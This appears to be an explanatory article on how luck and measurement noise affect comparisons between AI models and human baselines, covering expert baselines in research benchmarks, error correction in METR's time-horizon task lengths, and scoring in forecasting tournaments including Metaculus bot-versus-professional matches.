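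The main argument for many attempts is that AI runs are cheap. joelbkr argues that models should be allowed to keep working until their scores stop improving, or until they have cost more than a person would for the same task. OpenAI's PaperBench, in which models try to replicate research papers, did not meet this standard. Its human baseline was the best of three attempts by people with machine-learning PhDs, who also had four times as long as the models. The humans scored about twice as high as the best model, but taking their best attempt and giving them extra time both favored them.

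In TasteVal, an Opus 5.5 run cost an average of $282 and an expert attempt cost $9,123. For the price of one expert attempt, the model could make 32 runs, the best of which would be about 2.1 standard deviations above the model's average. For the price of three expert attempts, it could make 97. But 97 runs would use 3,880 hours of computing on the H100, compared with 120 hours for the three experts. TasteVal measures how much researchers can achieve with limited computing time, so the fair comparison would keep computing time equal and compare the best of three model runs with the best of three experts.

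Jaffe and Sherburn also tested best-of-k selection for models, with up to three runs on six of the tasks. They chose the run with the highest validation score and reported its result on separate test data. This removes luck specific to the validation data, but not the luck of trying a good idea early. The expert reference is less strict because it selects the best human results by their test scores.

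### Every human attempt in AppSci-Bench

Publishing every human attempt lets readers choose their own comparison. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can build other AI agents for business tasks. Two people attempted each of seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline describes people with AI help. The table compares their scores with the average of three attempts by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8.

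| The agent to be built | Human attempts | Human average | AI average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarizer of customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Contract reviewer | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Slide generator | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline service agent | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Analyst of customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
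| Banking service agent | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The AI beat the average of the two people on three of the seven tasks, but it beat the better of the two on only one, the slide generator. Across all seven, the AI's average score was 0.54, compared with 0.58 for the people and 0.66 for the better person on each task. Using the better person's score instead of the average triples the gap between people and AI, from 0.04 to 0.12.

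For the benchmark's headline model score, Srivastava and colleagues instead take the lowest score from three attempts at each test case, to reward consistency. This lowers Opus 4.8's result from 54% to 35%. They sensibly use the ordinary average to compare models with people, since comparing a model's worst results with the best human results would favor the humans on both sides of the comparison.

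The variation in an AI's repeated attempts is a poor substitute for measuring luck in people directly. Differences between attempts by one model on one task can only be luck. If we treat the published spreads as standard deviations, the AI's variance on six of the tasks was about a fifth of the variance between people, which would suggest that luck accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people. On the invoice checker, however, the AI had a spread of 0.38, while both people scored 0.99. Including this task would raise the estimated luck share above 100%.

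Records of how people worked can explain some of the gaps. Participants had to learn a simulated client's requirements by asking questions. On the banking task, the higher-scoring participant discovered 92% of the requirements and the other discovered 46%. On the contract and slide tasks, the two participants discovered equal shares but still scored more than 20 points apart. Even where the higher-scoring participant asked better questions, only another attempt would show whether that person usually does.

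### Measuring luck among experts

The most direct way to measure reliability is to have each expert attempt the same task twice and correlate the results. In TasteVal, another round of 24 attempts would cost about $219,000. The estimate would still be rough, because comparing experts only within the same task leaves few independent comparisons. If the true reliability were 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.2.

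Memory is a bigger problem. On a second attempt, experts would already know which ideas had worked and would be used to the setup. TasteVal automatically rejects experiments described too vaguely, and the experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 computing hours than in the first 10. If everyone improved by the same amount, the correlation would not change, but people who had a bad first attempt may have more left to learn.

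Parallel tasks avoid part of this problem. Jaffe and Sherburn published one example task that is not in the benchmark. In it, the test-taker chooses training data from web pages in nine languages. A second version could use new pages in nine other languages. Experts would need similar skills for both versions but couldn't reuse their first solution. The covariance between the two results would then estimate skill in this kind of task. General methods learned on the first version would still help on the second, so half the experts should start with each version.

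Using very different tasks would reduce such learning, but the covariance would then measure only skill that carries over between tasks. An expert in training data may be mediocre at defending models against attacks, and their specialized skill would be counted as luck. This would be appropriate for measuring general research ability, but not for a baseline that recruits a specialist for each task.

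As a partial check, the Coder could repeat all of an expert's experiments in the original order with new random seeds. This would take no further time from the expert and would capture noise from the Coder as well as from training. It would miss the effect of chance on the expert's decisions, because a different early result might have led the expert to try something else.

Publishing every attempt takes almost no work and shows how much the result depends on the choice of baseline, though it can't separate skill from luck by itself. For TasteVal, researchers could calculate the compute multiplier against each expert separately and average the results, which would compare a typical model run with a typical expert attempt. They could also remove the best expert from each task and see how far the multipliers rise. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) ranks AI systems among all 29 human teams in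 a data science competition, so readers can see how many teams each system beat and how far it was from the winner.

Reports often describe human baselines in much less detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, calls for reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had and a measure of statistical uncertainty for the human result. For a best-of-n baseline, that measure should account for the uncertainty from choosing the best attempt as well as from choosing the tasks.

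## METR's time horizons: task lengths taken from a few human timings

In TasteVal, luck in the expert attempts changes the result that a model has to beat. METR instead times people on software tasks to estimate how hard each task is, then reports how hard a task a model can complete. Luck in the human times therefore affects the difficulty scale itself. If someone happens to take six hours on a two-hour task, a model that solves it gets credit for a six-hour task. Statisticians call this problem errors in variables.

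### Reading a horizon from a curve

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response curve with human time in place of difficulty. Solving it for any success rate p gives

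horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With these values, the predicted success rate is 82% on a one-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task.

A 50% success rate rarely means even odds on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third in every run, failed about a third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest. The length estimates may be wrong for some of the tasks it always passed or always failed.

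### Timings and estimates

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, but no prior knowledge of the task they are given. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 1 hour and 3 hours, the geometric mean is √3, or about 1.7 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours. METR says ordinary averages would make the lengths about 25% greater.

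When METR has no usable human timing for a task, it uses an estimate by a researcher or an outside expert. Kwa and colleagues needed estimates for 21 of 169 tasks, and METR has since enlarged the set to 228. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts per task and that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates.

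The machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench are an exception, because each has a fixed length of 8 hours. A model passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours, so luck in the human attempts changes the pass mark instead of the length.

Task lengths also depend on who does the work. On a small set of real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. Timing more contractors would not remove this difference, so it comes from whose time is used to define a task's length rather than from chance.

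### How noisy one timing is

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of the noise in its task lengths. It assumed that each successful time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and that the logarithm of this factor follows a bell curve with the same spread for every task. The spread can then be estimated from tasks with several successful timings. For example, the natural logarithms of 1 hour and 3 hours differ by 1.10. Half the square of that difference is 0.60, which estimates the variance, and the square root of 0.60 gives a standard deviation of 0.78.

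Across all such tasks, METR also got a standard deviation of 0.78. About 80% of single timings should therefore be within a factor of 2.7 of the true length, which METR rounds to 3. Averaging n timings divides the standard deviation by √n, so four timings reduce it to 0.39. METR also compared researchers' advance estimates of task length with later successful timings. The standard deviation was 1.05, which puts 80% of estimates within a factor of about 4.

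The 0.78 includes differences in skill between the people, as well as their luck. Those skill differences would be worth keeping if the aim were to measure people, but here the aim is to measure the task, so they are a source of error just as luck is.

The figure for estimates is less reliable because METR could check an estimate only if someone later completed the task. It mostly uses estimates for tasks that nobody completed or attempted, which tend to be longer and may be harder to judge.

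### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter

The longest recorded lengths are subject to regression to the mean, because a task is more likely to top the list if its timing was too slow or its estimate too high. The size of the effect depends on how widely the true lengths vary. Suppose, for illustration, that their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.5 around a typical length of one hour. A single timing then has a reliability of 1.5² / (1.5² + 0.78²), or 0.79. The table applies the shrinkage formula, on the log scale, to a task recorded as 16 hours long.

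| Source of the 16-hour figure | SD of the noise | Reliability | Best estimate of the true length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four timings | 0.39 | 0.94 | 13.4 hours |
| One timing | 0.78 | 0.79 | 8.9 hours |
| An estimate | 1.05 | 0.67 | 6.4 hours |

At the other end of the scale, a task with a single timing of 4 minutes probably takes about 7.

These errors carry over to the models' horizons. The next table keeps the same assumptions, with one timing per task, and shows roughly what METR's curve would give for three imaginary models whose true β is 1.

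| True 50% horizon | Measured 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 8 hours | 14 hours | 2 hours | 2.1 hours |

The strongest model's horizon is overestimated the most, because it lies among tasks whose estimated lengths are mostly too high. The weakest model's horizon is underestimated for the opposite reason, and the middle model's 50% horizon is unaffected. Noise in the human timings therefore exaggerates the gap between weak and strong models in this example.

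The 80% horizon behaves differently because noise also flattens the curve. A strong model passes most tasks with a recorded length of one hour. If one of them really takes ten hours, the model will probably fail it, which noticeably lowers the success rate. A task that really takes ten minutes raises the rate only slightly, because the model would probably have passed a true one-hour task too. These errors don't cancel, so the success rate drops below 80% at a shorter length than it should. For the strongest model in the table, this effect almost exactly offsets the inflation at the top of the scale.

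### Capping the lengths and adding more noise

METR tested in two ways how much this noise affects its published horizons. It first counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some of them stayed above 8 hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the long horizons. But the cap is a crude correction, because it shortens tasks that really take 20 hours and doesn't correct a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

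The second method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), starts from the fact that nobody can remove the noise from the data but anyone can add more. METR's version has four steps:

1. Multiply each task length by a random factor with λ times the estimated noise variance of that length. With λ = 1, the total noise variance is twice the original.
2. Repeat this 200 times for each value of λ and calculate the model's horizon each time.
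3. Fit the curve e^(cλ) to the ratio between the new horizons and the original one.
4. Extend the curve to λ = −1, where the noise would be zero. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by e^(−c).

For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that doubling the noise variance raised the horizon by about 56% on average. Individual simulations ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Overall, METR estimates a reduction of about 30% for the leading models, but it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50% horizons, as we would expect for models well inside the range of task lengths. METR thinks the 80% horizons should rise by perhaps 20%, but finds it hard to exclude anything from 0% to 50%.

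The extrapolation is the weak point, because there are no data where λ is negative, and another curve that fits the simulations equally well could give a different answer at −1. The method also relies on the noise estimates of 0.78 and 1.05 being right. Reassuringly, the correction brought the results of different statistical models closer together. The figures below are for Opus 4.6, and most of the first column is calculated back from the changes that METR reports.

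| Type of curve | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | Change in 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model (METR's method) | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | +9% |
| The same, with a maximum success rate of 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | +11% |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | −6% |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | +9% |

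With one slope for all models, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's standard method, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed its advantage on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. The best-supported curve was therefore already close to the corrected figure.

### What happens to failed attempts

People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study. METR leaves the failures out when it calculates a task's length because, it says, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with how long the task takes.

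The effect of leaving out failed attempts depends on why people failed. Suppose the typical person needs 8 hours for a task, individual times have a log-scale standard deviation of 0.78, and everyone gives up after 8 hours. Half of them finish, which is close to the real success rate, and the geometric mean of their times is 4.3 hours. The recorded length is about half the typical time because it includes only the people who were fast or lucky. If half the people had instead failed by misreading the instructions, regardless of their speed, leaving them out would not bias the recorded length, because the successful times would still center on 8 hours.

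The omission would also lower the noise estimate. In the example where everyone gives up after 8 hours, the successful times have a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.78 without the cutoff. If many real failures were of this kind, METR's figure understates how much people's times vary.

Survival analysis offers an alternative. Medical researchers use it when a study ends before every patient has died, so they know only that some patients lived longer than a certain time. Similarly, an unsuccessful 8-hour attempt can count as evidence that the person needed more than 8 hours. If two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and a third gives up after 8, METR's method gives 2.8 hours, while survival analysis gives about 4.7 hours, assuming a standard deviation of 0.78. Survival analysis works well if people who stop early would have needed about as long as anyone else who was still working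 at that point. It overestimates the task's length if they stopped after submitting a wrong answer that a small correction would have fixed.

METR acknowledges that this approach would increase the task lengths, and lists the treatment of failures among the reasonable changes it has not yet made. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. That is about as large as the SIMEX correction for the leading models, but in the other direction. Reducing a horizon by 30% and then raising it by 28% to 47% leaves it between 10% lower and 3% higher than before. This is only a rough guide, since the two corrections may interact and nobody has estimated them together.

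Critics have made the more basic objection that METR counts a model's failures but ignores human failures. A model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours may be no worse than people at longer tasks, because people may also fail more than half the time. The critics propose fitting a logistic curve to the human success rates as well, and defining the horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross. By this measure, GPT-5's horizon was about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon.

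The crossing point is very sensitive to noise, however. Setting the two curves equal gives

log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

where the subscripts stand for the model and the people. When the slopes are nearly the same, the denominator is close to zero and the answer can be almost anything. For Claude Opus 4.5, it came to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Under the assumption that better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks, it fell to 36 minutes. METR puts little weight on its human success rates because it did not give people a strong enough incentive to finish. The proposal is right that a fair comparison should count failures on both sides, but these data are too weak to support it.

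### The larger uncertainty from the choice of tasks

METR considers its selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of its statistical choices. It computes confidence intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then individual tasks, then runs. These intervals have typically extended a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 tasks longer than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. The noise-corrected figure of 7.6 hours is well within that interval.

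A few tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where it had improved greatly on its predecessor, in one case from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result just shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point about an earlier stage, when only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models.

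Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to keep the curve low at those lengths. A hard task whose recorded length is too short has the same effect as an unexpected failure.

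Even when it is timed exactly, human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian modeled each task's difficulty for AI as a function of its human time, plus deviations for the task and its group of related tasks. The fitted function rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. There, a small change in a model's success rate changes its horizon a lot, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

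Resampling the tasks already captures much of the random error in their lengths, because each task's length has its own error. ErnestScribbler found that adding the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. But as with the expert baseline in TasteVal, resampling can't reveal a bias that affects the whole scale. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

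The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together, which hardly affects the growth rate. The task lengths also span a factor of about 10,000, so threefold errors in them have little effect on the growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied every length by random noise, their forecast barely changed, and none of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

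An error that grows or shrinks with task length could still distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using annotators' estimates of how long each issue would take. The horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for similar models on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated the easiest issues, which probably made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too fast. METR's longest tasks mostly have estimates instead of timings, so a consistent error in those could make progress since 2025 look faster or slower than it was. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have assigned its better engineers to the harder tasks, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public data.

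### Tasks longer than a working day

METR has changed both its calculations and its tasks. In early March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent horizons by making the curves too flat. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing task suite.

A larger revision followed on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and others estimated to take far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week,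 and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

Adding longer tasks relieves the shortage at the top of the scale, but their lengths are expensive to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing each of 50 new 32-hour tasks twice would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If all the attempts succeeded, two timings per task would put 80% of the lengths within a factor of two of their true values. Estimating the lengths would be much cheaper, but if the estimates are as noisy as the ones METR checked, a task estimated at 40 hours could plausibly take from 10 to 150 hours.

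## Forecasting tournaments: when the outcomes themselves are random

In a forecasting tournament, contestants state probabilities for future events, and the organizers score them when the outcomes are known. The organizers can't repeat an event such as an election, whereas METR can time a second engineer on the same task. Rerunning a language model shows how much its forecasts vary, but it doesn't remove the luck in the event, because a model that repeats the same probability gets the same score every time.

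### The Brier score and its two parts

Many tournaments use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question, it is

score = (X − q)²

where q is the stated probability and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. (Some tournaments double these figures.)

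If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p − 2pq + q². Adding and subtracting p² gives

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls the first part irreducible randomness. It is the same for every contestant because they all answer the same questions. The second part is the forecaster's own squared error. It is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters who know the true probability and report it get the best expected score. Over n questions, a forecaster whose root-mean-square error (q − p) is σ loses nσ² on average to inaccuracy.

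Nobody can observe p. Irreducible randomness is luck, as in the baseball analysis, and the amount of it depends on the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares skilled forecasters with always guessing 50%. Prediction markets beat that baseline by 0.04 Brier points in a study of sports, while professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. Sports leagues try to keep their games uncertain, which leaves less for a good forecaster to know.

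### A perfect forecaster with many rivals

Suppose 100 events each have a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster always says 0.5 and loses 0.25 on every question whatever the outcome, for a total of 25. A rival who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random loses 0.16 after leaning the right way and 0.36 after leaning the wrong way. The rival's total averages 26, with a standard deviation that Aldous puts at 0.98, so the rival beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. That requires leaning the right way on at least 56 of the 100 questions.

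A better forecaster will usually beat any one such rival, but is much less likely to beat a hundred of them. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, and 100 questions, with true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. One-on-one results looked like those in sport, with a perfect forecaster beating one with an error of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments. In the full field, however, the most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won.

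This is because the penalty for an error grows with the square of the error's size, while the luck it brings grows only in proportion to that size. The table again uses the simpler case in which every event has a probability of 0.5. Its last column assumes good luck of 2.5 standard deviations, about what the luckiest of 100 people can expect.

| Typical error | Expected score | Standard deviation | Score with very good luck |
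|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 0.05 | 25.3 | 0.5 | 24.0 |
| 0.10 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 23.5 |
| 0.15 | 27.3 | 1.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.20 | 29.0 | 2.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.30 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 26.5 |

The best forecasters make nearly the same predictions, so luck helps or hurts them together and their scores are nearly the same. Forecasters with errors of 0.10 to 0.15 score only slightly worse on average, but their predictions differ enough that a few can get very lucky.

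When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 0.15 to 0.45, better forecasters again became more likely to win, although the winners still came from the top ranks less often than intuition suggests. The best forecasters in this group also disagree with one another, so chance affects their scores too. Being less accurate than they are also worsens a forecaster's score more. Over 100 questions, increasing the error from 0 to 0.1 worsens the score by 1 point, while increasing it from 0.15 to 0.25 worsens it by 4.

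Baseball doesn't have this problem, because luck has about the same variance for every team. Mistakes in sport also usually hurt the player who makes them, since a badly aimed shot rarely goes in. But a forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% is almost as likely to be helped by the error as hurt by it.

### When contestants share their errors

Aldous's model assumes that contestants err independently, which he considers its more serious weakness. Real forecasters read the same news, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

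In a rough calculation, the perfect forecaster from the example almost never wins against 100 rivals with errors of 0.1 if the rivals' errors are independent. It wins about 16% of the time if any two rivals err in the same direction on 75% of the questions, and nearly 60% of the time if they do so on 95%. The paradox therefore weakens as forecasters become more alike, but the best forecaster becomes the likely winner only when agreement is very strong.

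The most accurate contestant's chance of winning also depends on whether the others err in the same direction. Aldous considered contestants who all overestimate probabilities. The most accurate one then has a comparatively good chance of winning, because fewer events than expected often happen, and the others' larger overestimates then count against them. When half the field overestimated and half underestimated, biased contestants again won some of the tournaments by luck.

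### Superforecasters who kept their lead

Even under Aldous's assumptions, tournament scores reflect skill more than luck. If every event has a probability of 0.5 and contestants' errors range evenly from 0 to 0.3, the variance of their expected scores is 7.2 and the average luck variance is 3.0, so the reliability is about 0.7. The average contestant has an expected score of 28. A winner with an error of 0.1 might score 23 but would have an expected score of 26 in the next tournament, so the expected lead over the average contestant would shrink from 5 points to 2.

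The best-known evidence of lasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The project gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title "superforecaster", according to Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Each year, it put its top performers in elite teams. Mellers and colleagues, whom Aldous quotes, reported in 2015 that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean 2 years in a row".

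If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of forecasters score on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a reliability of 0.7, the shrinkage formula predicts that this lead will fall to 1.7 the next year. With four times as many questions, reliability would be 0.9 and the lead would fall only to 2.2. If the lead doesn't shrink at all, either reliability is close to 1 or the forecasters improved enough to offset the regression.

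Selection and teamwork probably both contributed. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the luck from the scores, but members of the elite teams also had able colleagues to learn from. Aldous points out that if picking top performers identifies talent less well than it seems to, the case for training and teamwork becomes stronger. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have left a random half of the top scorers out of the elite teams and compared the two halves a year later.

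The superforecasters' record is good evidence that the top 2% were skilled as a group, but much weaker evidence about the ranking within that group, where Aldous's paradox applies.

### How many questions it takes

In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) asks how long a tournament has to be before skill outweighs luck. He compares a forecaster who is off by 0.1 with one who knows the true probabilities, which are all close to 0.5. On a single question, the error worsens the score by 0.01 on average, while luck has a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 questions, the standard deviation of luck in the average score falls to 0.01, and the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of winning. After 400 questions, that chance is about 2%. Halving the error to 0.05 quadruples the number of questions needed to separate the two forecasters equally well.

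Since nobody knows the true probabilities, the practical method is to compare two forecasters question by question. If one says q and the other says r, the difference between their scores is

(X − q)² − (X − r)² = (r − q)(2X − q − r)

When two forecasters answer the same question, the outcome affects the difference between their scores only to the extent that their forecasts disagree, so most of their shared luck cancels out, as it does when two models answer the same benchmark items. If they forecast r and q for an event with probability p, the variance of the difference is 4p(1 − p)(r − q)², which is at most (r − q)². If their forecasts typically differ by δ, the difference between their average scores over n independent questions therefore has a standard deviation of at most δ/√n.

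For forecasts that typically differ by 0.1, this is 0.01 after 100 questions, so a gap of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. MacKay applied this rule of thumb to the World Cup forecasting tournament held by the University of York's mathematics department in 2010, which he had won by 0.002 over 64 matches. He concluded that he had probably been lucky.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska. By the same bound, if the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 0.06, luck could give the gap between the scores a standard deviation of up to 0.015, which is as large as the gap itself. The races also weren't independent. The superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats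 in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four won, so one correct judgment about the national mood could explain much of the lead.

### Scoring against a better estimate than the outcome

An event either happens or doesn't, so its outcome is a very noisy indication of its probability. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose scoring each forecast against an estimate based on the other contestants' forecasts instead. In their example, an event with a true probability of 5% happens, and a forecaster who said 6% gets a very poor Brier score of 0.88. If the most accurate other contestants averaged 4%, the same forecaster would score 0.0004 against that average.

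WOMAC picks the reference group by its accuracy on real outcomes, so that contestants aren't rewarded just for agreeing with the majority. For each contestant and question, it ranks the other contestants by their accuracy on the other questions, then averages the forecasts of the most accurate. Using roughly the top 5% gave the best results.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two real tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions, scored every forecaster by both methods, and checked how well each set of scores predicted the forecasters' squared errors on 10 other questions. WOMAC's scores predicted those errors better in both tournaments.

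The method has an advantage because it averages out individual errors in the reference group, so it can't remove errors the whole group shares. A forecaster who correctly sees something all the other good forecasters missed would lose points for it. WOMAC is therefore better suited to finding reliably good forecasters than to finding an exceptional one who disagrees with them.

### Choosing a winner without crowning the top score

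Giving the prize to the best score also changes what people forecast. MacKay was leading the York tournament with a few matches left, and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. Contestants who are behind have an incentive to make extreme forecasts and hope for luck. Paying people in proportion to their Brier scores would avoid both problems, but many tournaments have only one prize.

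In an extreme case, a perfect forecaster has no chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues imagine three contestants who make the same perfect forecasts on every event except one. On that event, the first gives the true probability, the second says 100% and the third says 0%, so one of the last two always wins.

Their alternative is a lottery for each event. With n forecasters, and with a score of 1 minus the squared error, a forecaster's chance of winning an event's lottery is

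1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. In a single-event version of the example with a true probability of 0.5, the perfect forecaster's chance of winning rises from 0 to 42%, and the other two have 29% each. Forecasting honestly maximizes each forecaster's own chance of winning, provided that the events are independent. The best forecaster's chance approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

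However, the lotteries add luck of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues note that with n forecasters, this rule needs on the order of n log n events to find the best one, while picking the top scorer needs only about log n if everyone is honest. They know of no important competition that has adopted the lottery rule.

Contrary to a common assumption, contestants can have good reason to distort their forecasts even in a long tournament, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Suppose one forecaster knows each event's probability, which is always either 90% or 10%, while the rivals always say 50%. However many events there are, the informed forecaster can improve the chance of winning by saying 70% and 30% instead, because a smaller but steadier lead is safer. The informed forecaster would almost certainly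 win a long tournament anyway, so this distortion mainly harms people who want to use the forecasts.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs regular tournaments between AI forecasting bots and its Pro Forecasters, people it selected for their past accuracy and clear explanations. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 10 Pros and 173 bots forecast the same 99 scored questions. The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which were hidden from the bots.

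Metaculus combined each side into a team so that it compared a group with a group, and used the median forecast for yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots with the best results on a separate set of questions for the bot team, which avoids the winner's curse.

The match uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On each question, it is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / Pro team's probability)

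A negative score means the Pros did better. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did, in relative terms, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% lower. The table shows the average for each season. The last interval is calculated from the published p-value.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
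| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The Pros' lead was larger than luck could easily explain in three of the first four seasons, but not in 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap. The teams may still differ, since the interval includes a lead of about 6 points for either side. If the spring gap of 1.25 points were real, a tournament would need about 1,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

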